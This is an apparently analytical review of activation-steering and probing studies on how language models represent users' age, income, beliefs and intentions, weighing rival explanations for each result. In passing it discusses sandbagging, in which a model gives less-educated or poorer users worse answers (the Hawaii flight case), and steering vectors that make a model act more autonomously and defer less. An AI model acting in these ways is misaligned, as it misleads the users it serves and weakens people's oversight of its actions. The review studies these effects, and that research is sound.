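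The researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute, and the model answered each one twice, for example once while steered towards "older adult" and once towards "adolescent". They then asked GPT-4 to identify which answer came from which steering direction.

| Attribute | Accuracy as a probe: reading | Accuracy as a probe: control | Steering success: reading | Steering success: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
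| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at reading, but the control probes were better at steering, with 117 successes out of 120 compared with 105 for the reading probes. The gap in reading was wider on real text. On comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe identified gender with 85 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for the control probe.

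Chen and colleagues suggest that control probes steer better because they learned from activations in which the model was handling many different requests. The token positions suggest another reason. After "the gender of this user is", the model is preparing to write a word like "female", which seldom appears in advice about hairstyles. At the end of the user's message, it is preparing the reply, so the control vector, like the beginner vector, may include the reply's opening words. In the published examples, answers steered towards "adolescent" begin with "Hey there!" and contain emoji, while one steered towards "older adult" begins with "Good day!" GPT-4 could have told many pairs apart by the first line. But the advice also changed, from rock climbing and kayaking to croquet and bird watching.

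General damage can't explain these success rates. If steering had merely damaged the answers, GPT-4 couldn't have told whether the model was steered towards an older or a younger user, and guessing would have given 50 per cent. Word promotion could still explain the results, because the word "croquet" is itself associated with older people.

The education vector may also have the wrong label. When Chen and colleagues pushed the model towards "some schooling" and asked about supply and demand, it talked about toys and the kids who want them. An explanation of molecular biology in the same style wrongly called a protein a cell's new copy of itself. The category covers anyone who has not reached high school, including primary-school pupils, so many of the invented users were probably children. A vector for "the user is a child" would explain the toys better than one for "the user has little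 education".

### No direct flights to Hawaii

In one question, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. Without steering, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After steering towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed no direct flights were available.

The label doesn't predict this answer. Taking the user to be poor could explain why the model recommends the cheaper ticket, but not the claim that there are no direct flights, since the user's income has no bearing on airline timetables. Word promotion could produce the answer in two steps. If the vector raises the logits of "affordable", "budget" and "layover", the model may first recommend a flight with a layover. A remark that there are no direct flights is then a natural continuation, because that is a common reason for taking such a flight. Disruption could also produce the answer, since strong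 steering makes models invent facts, as Braun and colleagues found with summaries.

The represented-meaning explanation holds only if the model has learned to give poorer users worse information. It may have learned this. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on "sandbagging", in which models may give worse answers to users who seem less educated. A researcher could check by asking the unsteered model the same question in conversations where the user is clearly short of money. If it sometimes denies that direct flights exist there too, the vector has reproduced something the model does with real users. Otherwise, the denial is an off-target effect.

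Two further requests would help to separate the explanations:

- "Is there a direct flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu?" and "Does every flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu make a stop?" A model that has lost the fact answers "no" and then "yes". A vector that promotes negative words gives "no" twice. A vector that changes only the user's income leaves both answers correct.
- "The direct flight costs $210 and the one with a layover costs $340. Which should I take?" A poorer user should take the direct flight, whereas a promoted "layover" favours the other.

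Random vectors at the same dose would show how often damage alone makes the model deny the flights.

Another case is harder to explain as injected words. A participant in the dashboard's user study asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he then set his socioeconomic status to low, the new itinerary covered 8 days. The word "eight" isn't associated with poverty, but a shorter trip is cheaper. However, this is a single answer, and steering can also disrupt a model enough that it gets a number wrong.

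The user study also produced some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. We would expect these errors to occur together if the dashboard's reading and the chatbot's behaviour depend on the same internal value. However, the probe may have based its reading on the chatbot's earlier mentions of dresses.

### A user vector trained on the model's own answers

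Invented users may not resemble real ones, so Holmov, Huang and colleagues (*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, 2026) started from about 58,000 texts, a mix of real chatbot conversations and adversarial prompts, and prompted the model itself to describe the user. They covered 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, mood and trust in AI, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

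They first put multiple-choice questions about the user to the model and recorded its probabilities. Then they trained two matrices and left the model itself unchanged. Matrix A compresses the activation h at the end of the conversation into a user vector u of 128 numbers. Matrix B writes u into a second copy of the model, which sees the question but not the conversation:

u = Ah

activation in the copy = its own activation + Bu

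Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives the same probabilities as the original. To steer from "male" to "female", the researchers added the difference between the two groups' mean user vectors through B. They tested 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations for each pair, and measured how often the model's answers about the user flipped.

| Share of answers that flipped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
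|---|---|---|---|
| Trained user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Difference of means on the ordinary activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Random vector | 13% | 27% | 15% |

Each figure comes from the best dose at which no more than 15 per cent of the answers broke down. Some doses were large. In Llama they ranged from 0.16 to 1.91 times the average length of the activations.

In Llama, the random-vector results rule out disruption as the main cause. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where a random vector flipped more than half as many answers as the trained one. With three random vectors per condition, no single condition could give a p-value below 0.25, so Holmov and colleagues pooled 20 conditions and counted how often the trained vector beat all three. It did so in 18 conditions in Llama and 15 in each of the other models, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Even so, *SteerCheck* (2026)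 warns that the way a vector was constructed can produce a steering effect unrelated to its label.

Holmov and colleagues rotated the options so that every value appeared at every letter, and they varied the wording, sometimes using "abusive" instead of "adversarial". A constant push towards one letter, the problem that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* exposed, is therefore unlikely to explain the flips. But a vector that adds the idea of "female" to whatever the model writes next could still produce them. This concern is more serious because training optimised B to change the answers to these multiple-choice questions, which is also what the flip rate measures.

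A model's answers about a user are also different from how it treats that user. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which the vector changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but the only open-ended behaviour they measured systematically was refusal, which they tested after editing the user's apparent intent.

The edits were not very specific either. In Llama, changing one attribute flipped 37 per cent of the answers about the other twelve. Some of this could be reasonable inference, since a model may infer that a user with less schooling earns less. But the vectors for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. If adding one of these vectors changes the model's behaviour, that can't show that "the user trusts AI" is a better label for it than "the user means no harm".

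Another result from Holmov and colleagues bears on the Hawaii test. Probes trained on prompts that state a fact, such as "I don't have much money," scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. They conclude that stated and inferred facts can lead to quite different representations. Since they used only four phrasings for each fact, the probes may just have learned the phrasings. Either way, a researcher who wants to know how a model treats poorer users should include conversations that imply low income without mentioning it.

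### Another user's vector, and the same vector reversed

Comparing a steering vector with another person's vector can show whether it is specific to one person, which a comparison with a random vector can't. In *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the word-clue vectors, a language model played 40 users based on LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user held 60 conversations with a Qwen3 model and asked for changes to its replies. For each conversation, the best version of the method subtracts the average activation over the model's first reply from the average over its last. The mean of these differences across a user's conversations is that user's vector.

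The researchers then added the vector while the model wrote about new topics. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the user's profile and chose between pairs of answers. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 240 points means winning about 80 per cent of the time. Steering raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1342 to 1592 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

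For five of the users, they compared the user's own vector with those of five other people. The user's own vector scored 32 to 72 points higher in the smaller model and 37 to 105 higher in the larger, depending on the settings, which means the judge would prefer it in roughly 55 to 65 per cent of direct comparisons. They also tried the reversed vector for all 40 users. At the best setting, the original scored about 240 points higher than the reversed vector in the smaller model and 282 higher in the larger.

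Wang and colleagues take both controls as evidence that the gains come from the user's own preferences, but the first control suggests that most of the gain has another source. Comparing the lead over other people's vectors with the total gain of 241 or 250 points implies that another person's vector would have produced roughly 58 to 87 per cent of that gain. This estimate is rough because the lead comes from five users and several settings, while the total gain comes from all 40 users at the best setting. The shared part of the gain could come from added detail. The last reply in a conversation follows several requests for improvement, so it is probably more detailed than the first, whoever the user is, and the judge may prefer detail. The paper lists random vectors and response length among its controls but reports no results for either.

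Disruption alone cannot explain the large gap between the original and reversed vectors, but the size of the gap is odd. If the two vectors had equal and opposite effects, their ratings would differ by nearly 500 points. The measured gap is only about as large as the original vector's gain over no steering, which suggests that the reversed vector did little or no harm. The ratings come from separate contests and may not be comparable, but testing a random vector would have shown whether the judge favours any steered answer over an unsteered one.

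Neither control rules out that the vector works by promoting particular words. Reversing the vector can never rule this out. Comparing it with another user's vector doesn't either, because if a user keeps asking for derivations, their vector will contain more of whatever makes "proof" and "therefore" likely. The vector also comes entirely from the model's replies, so "write like this" describes it at least as well as "this user prefers such answers". The profiles contain no preferences, so one language model guessed them from a career history when simulating the user, and another guessed them again when judging the answers.

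### What a character in a story believes

Vectors for beliefs have one advantage over vectors for age or income, which is that a story can determine the right answer exactly. In one story from the BigToM benchmark, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap and believes the pitcher contains almond milk. In the false-belief version, she doesn't see it and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

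Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to two 7-billion-parameter models, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads. For many heads, the probes could predict whether the statement was true in the story. For a smaller group in the middle layers of the Mistral model, they could also predict whether the character believed it, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Another probe distinguished all four combinations of belief and truth. They then steered the heads along the probes' directions while the models answered questions about the character's belief.

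| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both versions right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| The character believes it | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| It is not true in the story | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
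| The character believes it, and it is not true | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along the direction labelled with the character's belief alone had almost no effect, although probes could decode that belief. The combined direction raised Mistral's score on false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent and DeepSeek's from 47 to 74. Both models' scores on true beliefs fell by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's loss to a rise in invalid responses, such as saying it was uncertain.

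Disruption can't explain the gains, because random directions in the same heads changed little, and a model reduced to guessing would score about 50 per cent, not 66 or 74. Nor can promoting a fixed list of words, because one direction worked on stories about many different objects. But the direction could make the model prefer answers that describe the situation before the change. That preference would favour the correct answer in every false-belief story but the wrong one whenever the character's belief is true.

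For DeepSeek, this explains nearly the whole result. After steering, it got 63 per cent of stories right in one version and 74 per cent in the other. Those figures add up to 137, so it had to get at least 37 per cent right in both versions, and it got 38 per cent. It was therefore right in exactly one version of about 61 per cent of the stories, up from 46 per cent before steering. Leaving invalid responses aside, being right in exactly one version means giving the same answer whether or not the character saw the change, so steering made DeepSeek less sensitive to what the character knew.

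In Mistral, the share of stories with both versions right rose from 31 to 58 per cent. This could be a real improvement, but a constant preference could also produce it. Suppose that Mistral's log-odds of "oat" against "almond" are −1 when Noor misses the swap and −4 when she sees it. The model distinguishes the two cases but answers "almond" in both. Adding the same 2 to both gives +1 and −2, which makes both answers right even though the addition contains nothing about Noor. Similarly, Yuan and Vlachos found that a constant added to the labels' logits matched a steering vector.

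However, the loss on true beliefs is consistent with a represented belief. The combined direction stands for a character who is mistaken, so a model that treats Noor as mistaken even when she saw the swap should get those stories wrong. A preference for the original state predicts the same pattern, and different questions would be needed to separate the two accounts. A model that has only changed its view of Noor should still answer "almond milk" when asked what the pitcher really contains, and also when asked what the coworker believes, since the coworker made the swap. A preference for the original state favours "oat milk" on the first question.

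Zhu and colleagues also tested the combined direction on questions about what the character will do next. It raised the false-belief score from 30 to 40 per cent in Mistral and from 48 to 57 per cent in DeepSeek. The share of items with both versions answered correctly rose by 7 points in Mistral and 6 in DeepSeek. These answers describe actions, so the direction does more than make an object's name more likely. It might still make the model favour whichever action fits the original state.

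Later work gives further reason for caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models' representations of what is true in a story are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories designed to defeat shortcuts such as copying or favouring the most recent information. Repeating the steering experiment on such stories would show whether Mistral still improves when those shortcuts don't work.

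### Whether emotion explains better answers about beliefs

Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, studied what changes inside a model when steering improves its answers about beliefs. They built CAA vectors for Gemma-3-4B by contrasting correct with incorrect statements about what a character believes. Steering raised the model's accuracy from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent on 1,000 false-belief stories with two options each.

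The steered model still scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A vector that only made the model worse at following the story would also move accuracy towards 50 per cent, as would a strong push towards the letter "a", because Chulo and Joshi randomised the order of the options. They report that 217 answers changed from wrong to right, which implies that about 75 changed from right to wrong. Steering therefore changed 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 23 per cent of the right ones. If it had replaced answers at random, the two rates should have been about equal, so pure guessing doesn't quite fit, but noise that changes only close decisions might. The test included neither random vectors nor true-belief stories, so a preference for the original state of affairs also remains possible, though building the vector from equal numbers of true and false beliefs should have reduced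 it.

To find out what had changed, they trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" on short first-person texts that Gemma had written, then counted the layers from 10 to 20 in which each probe detected its action. On average, steering raised the count for perceiving emotion by 1.73 layers and lowered the count for questioning by 1.24, though their abstract gives 2.23 and 0.78. They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement.

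Emotion mediates the gain only if the vector increases emotional processing and that increase causes the better answers. The experiment offers uncertain support for the first step and none for the second. Chulo and Joshi built their vectors for layers 14 to 30 and presumably added them there, so from layer 14 upwards the probes read activations that already contain the steering vector. If that vector points partly along the direction for perceiving emotion, adding it raises the probe reading directly, whether or not any later computation responds to the vector.

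The second step has no support. The emotion readings also rose when the researchers gave the model the wrong answer and measured its activations after that answer, so the rise doesn't indicate success. Generating hypotheses rose almost as much as perceiving emotion, by 1.63 layers, so it could play the same role.

A researcher could test directly whether emotion mediates the gain by adding the belief vector and, at each later layer, holding the component along the emotion directions at its unsteered value. If emotion does mediate the gain, accuracy should fall back towards 32.5 per cent, and it should fall less when she instead holds the same number of unrelated directions fixed. She could also add the emotion directions alone to see whether they improve the answers. Finally, she could compare the 217 stories that steering corrected with those it left wrong. A larger rise in the emotion readings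 for the corrected stories would at least connect the readings with the improvement.

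## Steering what the model takes the user to want

A user's age and education stay the same from one message to the next, but what she wants can change, and she often doesn't say it. Someone who shows a friend a finished birdhouse may want congratulations or a list of faults, and the friend has to work out which. A single-author preprint from July 2026 on communicative intent (what a sender is trying to achieve with a message) examines whether language models represent this difference and whether steering can make them act on it. The author also ran controls for three rival explanations: disruption, word promotion, and the possibility that the vector just makes the model give less feedback.

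### Two messages with the same ending

The author wrote the messages in pairs that differ only in their opening and end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender is just sharing the result and wants recognition, and in the other she asks for a critical assessment. Sixty objects and eight phrasings of each opening give 960 messages.

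The probe reads the activation at the last token. Both messages end with the same words, so any difference in that activation must come from the opening, through attention. The author tested the probe on phrasings absent from its training data. At its best layer, its accuracy was 1.00 in all six models, which have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A classifier based on word counts scored between 0.46 and 0.48, no better than guessing.

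The probe therefore doesn't depend on the same words reappearing. But the word-count classifier is a weak baseline, because it can't connect "blunt" with "harsh" unless both appear in its training data. The model's own input vectors for such words are probably already similar. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the average of those input vectors would show how much the model adds by inferring what the sender means.

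Another possible explanation is that the probe detects only whether the sender asked for anything. To test this, the author rewrote the recognition messages to include a request as well, such as a plea to celebrate and leave out any notes. The probe's peak accuracy in four models was still 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

A probe applied at the end of a message could detect the reply the model may already be preparing instead of the sender's intention. Here the models' behaviour counts against that, because three of them offered unwanted feedback on more than a third of the recognition messages, yet the probe distinguished these messages from the others without error.

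### From 0.65 to 0.98

Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B gave a bare acknowledgement, the fitting reply, to 65 per cent of 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition. To steer it, the author added the weight vector of a logistic probe at layer 30 of 36 to the last position while the model wrote. A coefficient set the vector's length as a multiple of the average activation's length at that layer. The share of fitting replies rose to 82 per cent at a coefficient of 0.5 and to 98 per cent at 1.0. At 1.5 the text broke down, and the author excluded that setting.

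The full effect therefore needs a large edit. At a coefficient of 1.0, the vector has the same length as a typical activation, and the next coefficient tested was too high.

| Model | Recognition messages with a fitting reply, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
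| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Steering made a clear difference only in the first three models. The other three usually gave a fitting reply without it, and their small gains are within the margin of error.

For four of the six models, the author chose the steering layer on the same messages used to measure the effect, which tends to exaggerate it. The author also tested Qwen-3B and Llama using separate messages to choose the layer. In those tests, fitting replies rose from 70 to 100 per cent in Qwen-3B and from 53 to 87 per cent in Llama, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gain in these two.

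An explicit instruction about the sender's intention raised Qwen-3B's score to 93 per cent, about as much as steering did. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent. The author suggests that the model took the hint as permission to help.

### Where the probe reads well and steering fails

The author first tried the standard recipe, a difference of means at the layer where the probe was most accurate. It failed a minimal check, which was that the model should offer feedback more often when steered towards evaluation than towards recognition. The logistic probe's direction at a later layer passed. The author concludes that the difference of means mixes the user's intention with the model's behaviour, so steering needs the direction that best separates the two kinds of message.

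This comparison changes both the layer and the direction, and the change of layer alone could explain the failure. At layer 24 of Qwen-3B, where the probe was perfect, steering with the logistic direction also did almost nothing (67 per cent, against 65 without steering), but at layer 28 it reached 100 per cent. Testing a difference of means at layer 28 or 30 would show whether the method of computing the direction caused the failure.

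Other evidence favours the difference of means. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous series of directions from a probe-like direction to the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means.

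The two results don't strictly contradict each other. For sentiment, the best probing direction steered about as well as the difference of means, so the gap between them depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker also computed their directions from a formula. They point out that a trained logistic probe can arrive at a different direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

The vector may act on the model's choice of first words. In Qwen-3B, steering became effective at layer 28, where the logit lens also showed a sharp rise in the probability of acknowledging openers such as "Congratulations", which had been low in earlier layers. In Llama, steering already helped at layer 14 of 32, but the author didn't check when the openers appeared there.

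### Random vectors that came close

To test for disruption, the author steered replies to 24 messages in both directions and counted offers of feedback. In Qwen-3B, 17 replies offered feedback when steered towards evaluation and 3 when steered towards recognition, a separation of 14. In Qwen-7B the counts were 19 and 3, a separation of 16. None of 48 random vectors of equal length matched these separations in either model (p = 0.02).

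However, the margin was a single reply. The best random vectors had separations of 13 and 15, and one tie would have doubled the p-value. Damage that affects both directions equally cancels out of this measure, so these two vectors must have pushed the model towards or away from feedback. Most random vectors had much smaller effects, in either direction. But the author had chosen the layer because the intent vector worked there, which gave it an advantage over the random vectors.

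The result also depends on the length of the reply. These replies stopped at 45 tokens, or about 35 words. With a limit of 100 tokens, Qwen-3B's separation fell to 4, well below the best random vector's 12. Llama's intent vector, by contrast, only tied with the best random vector at 45 tokens but beat it by 7 to 3 at 100. Qwen-7B's separation was still 14 at 100 tokens.

Random vectors may do so well because the models were close to undecided. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer, a strong random vector had a similar effect on many of the errors that the models made with low confidence, but on few of those made with high confidence. The intent vector likewise worked best in the three models that offered unwanted feedback about 40 per cent of the time.

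The author also built twelve vectors per model from shuffled labels, and the largest separations these produced were 10 and 9. In an earlier run, one such vector had tied with the real one in Qwen-7B.

### Three tests for opening words

A vector added at a late layer might only make the model more likely to begin with "Congratulations", and a warm reply without criticism would then follow. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematics worked largely this way. The author tested the idea in three ways, this time with replies of 100 tokens. The opener direction in the table is the difference between the unembedding rows for acknowledging openers and those for openers that offer feedback.

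| Test | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the intent vector and the opener direction (absolute value) | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Separation, whole reply | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Separation, first sentence removed | −2 | 14 | 4 |
| Separation when steering with the opener direction | −1, incoherent | −16, 2 of 24 replies coherent | 1, all replies coherent |

The author counts the small cosines as evidence in all three models. They are convincing for the direct path in Qwen-7B and Llama, but less so in Qwen-3B. There the cosine of 0.138 is about six times what is typical for a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and the vector is as long as the activation it is added to. Later layers could also turn a vector into opening words that can't be read from the vector directly, much as attention heads made the refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues readable.

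Removing the first sentence before scoring leaves the separation unchanged in Qwen-7B. In Llama just over half remains, and in Qwen-3B none does. Even in Qwen-7B, the vector may not have affected the second sentence directly, because the model generated it with the first in context. After opening with "Congratulations on finishing it!", the model may continue in that tone even without the vector. Giving the unsteered model the same first sentence would show how much of the later text follows from the opening alone.

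Steering with the opener direction is informative only in Llama, where the text stayed coherent and the vector had almost no effect. In the two Qwen models, the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent, so those results can't show what promoting openers would do. A better comparison would use a lower strength, at which acknowledging openers are as frequent as they are with the intent vector.

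Opening words are thus an unlikely explanation in Qwen-7B and probably not the whole explanation in Llama, but they remain a serious possibility in Qwen-3B. When Qwen-3B was steered towards recognition, only 3 of 24 short replies offered feedback, but 17 of the 24 longer ones did. The model congratulated the sender first and then went back to giving advice. A model that took her to want only recognition would have no reason to switch to advice after a few sentences.

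Another way to test for word promotion is to steer only while the model reads the message. The direct path can then affect no more than the first token of the reply. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports such a test for a vector labelled "autonomy". Steering only while the model read the prompt made it ask less and act more, each by about 0.6 standard deviations. There was no measurable effect when the vector was applied only while the model wrote. If the intent vector behaved the same way, its effect could not come from a constant push on the words of the reply.

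### A vector for less feedback

The two kinds of message differ by definition in whether the sender wants feedback, so the vector could mean "offer less feedback" without representing anything about the sender. Vectors with different labels can control the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, every trait vector mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, whatever trait it was supposed to represent.

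To test whether the intent vector carries an intention or just a tendency to withhold feedback, the author fitted a second direction to the models' replies alone, separating those that offered feedback from those that were only acknowledgements. Its cosine similarity with the intent vector was 0.09 to 0.13 in the three models, against 0.01 to 0.09 for random directions. The author considers this decisive evidence that the vector carries an intention.

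Perpendicular vectors can steer a model in the same way, so a small cosine doesn't show that two vectors affect later computation differently. If the log-odds of offering feedback equal the sum of two coordinates of the stream, the vectors (−3, 0) and (0, −3) each lower the log-odds by 3. The refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues also shared most of their connections despite low cosines. In Llama, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two truthfulness vectors with a cosine of 0.08. The answers differed by only 0.11 standard deviations, but the comparison lacked an unsteered baseline.

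Noise in the estimated feedback direction also lowers its cosine with the intent vector. The paper fits the feedback direction to unsteered replies, about 65 per cent of one kind and 35 per cent of the other, and acknowledges that it is less precise than the intent probe. If this estimate had a cosine of 0.2 with the true feedback direction, an intent vector identical to the true direction would also score only 0.2. Fitting the feedback direction separately on two halves of the replies would reveal this much noise, because the two estimates would have a cosine of only about 0.02 with each other. If their cosine were 0.15 instead, the full estimate would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction, and its noise alone could not explain a value as low as 0.13.

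Another of the author's tests suggests that cosines are a poor guide here. Before running it, the author predicted that the intent direction would align more closely with the opening words of the reply in models that already act on the intention. The three models that often ignored the intention had cosines of 0.06 to 0.12, while the three that usually acted on it had cosines of 0.00, 0.14 and 0.30. The prediction failed because the two groups overlapped.

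### Criticism that users had asked for

When the recognition vector was also applied to messages whose senders had explicitly asked for criticism, the share of replies that gave it fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12 in the two Qwen models, and from 0.68 to 0.42 in Llama. At these doses, the vector makes the model treat most users as if they wanted no feedback, rather than helping it do what each user wants.

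The author interprets the result as the inserted intention overriding the sender's request. A vector that changed what the model takes the sender to want from criticism to recognition should produce this result, but so should one that only made the model give less feedback.

The results are roughly what we would expect if the vector lowered each model's log-odds of offering feedback by a fixed amount, whatever the sender had written. If we count every unfitting reply to a recognition message as an offer of feedback, steering reduced Llama's log-odds of feedback by about 1.5 on recognition messages and 1.1 on requests for criticism. The corresponding reductions were 2.5 and 3.4 in one Qwen model, and 3.3 and 3.8 in the other.

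The probe's perfect accuracy also raises a problem for the claim about goals. If Qwen-3B already registers that the sender wants recognition, setting this value again should change nothing, and the share of fitting replies should stay at 65 per cent. The author argues that the model represents the intention but often fails to act on it, and that the vector restores the intention's influence on the reply. This is possible, because a probe can separate two groups perfectly even when the difference between them is too small to affect the reply, and steering may enlarge that difference.

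On that account, though, the vector works at layers where the model is already turning the intention into a reply. This makes it hard to distinguish from a vector for the decision to acknowledge the birdhouse and leave out the advice. One could separate the sender's goal from the model's habit of offering feedback by asking which of two friends to show the birdhouse to first, then swapping the descriptions of the admiring friend and the critical one.

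### Support or help

The author repeated the experiment with two other pairs of intentions. The first pair was wanting to vent and wanting a solution. Steering raised the share of replies that respected a wish to vent from 70 to 98 per cent for Qwen-3B and from 88 to 98 per cent for Llama. These messages are easier to tell apart by their words, and the word-count classifier reached 0.79. The author points out that it is hard to ask to vent without using words about venting.

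The second pair avoided this problem. The sender describes a difficulty, and only the context suggests whether she wants support or practical help. Word counts scored only 0.57 in all six models, while the probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86. The models' replies reflected the difference only weakly. Llama offered unsolicited solutions in 10 per cent of replies to senders who wanted support and 15 per cent of replies to those who wanted help.

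Steering towards support reduced the number of solutions, but so did random vectors. The separation was 6 in Qwen-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5, while the best random vectors reached 19 and 16. Of the 48 random vectors, about 14 matched or beat the real one in Qwen-3B (p = 0.31) and about 6 did in Phi-3.5 (p = 0.14). The author accepts this as a null result and claims only that the models represent the intention.

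This is the pair where steering failed the control, and it is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by inferring what a user wants, because the sender never states what they want. The clear results come from messages that differ in whether the sender asks for criticism.

### How the replies were scored

The main outcome measure uses a list of words and phrases that offer feedback, criticism or help. A reply counts as fitting a recognition message if it passes a check for minimum length and repetition and contains nothing from the list. A vector that only discouraged words like "feedback" and "suggestion" would therefore score well even if the model expressed its criticism in other terms.

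The author and two volunteers labelled replies by hand to validate the word list. The author also compared the list with a classifier based on sentence embeddings, which classifies a reply by whether it is closer in meaning to typical feedback or to typical acknowledgement. In the four models compared, the two measures agreed on 90 to 98 per cent of steered replies but only 57 to 88 per cent of unsteered ones.

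The measured size of the effect depends on which scoring method is used. Unsteered Qwen-7B scores 60 per cent on the word list but 90 on the embedding classifier, which leaves little room for steering to improve the score. The author examined the replies on which the two methods disagreed and found warm ones that went on to offer tips, which the embedding classifier had scored by their tone. That is a good reason to prefer the word list here. Graders who see the sender's message and the full reply, without knowing whether the model was steered, would provide a stronger measure than either.

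The range of messages is also narrow, since all the main results depend on eight pairs of openings. For a small check, the author wrote 23 freer messages, including one from someone who had just run five kilometres without stopping for the first time. The share of fitting replies to senders who wanted recognition rose from 62 to 100 per cent. The same person wrote both sets of messages, so they may share habits of phrasing.

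The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The largest steered model has 14 billion parameters and already acted on the intention in 82 per cent of cases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the author did not steer, also represented the intention and usually acted on it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how such a vector would work in the much larger models that most people now use.

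No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The author has released the code and the messages, and the basic experiment on Qwen-3B runs on an ordinary processor, so a replication would take little work or computing power.
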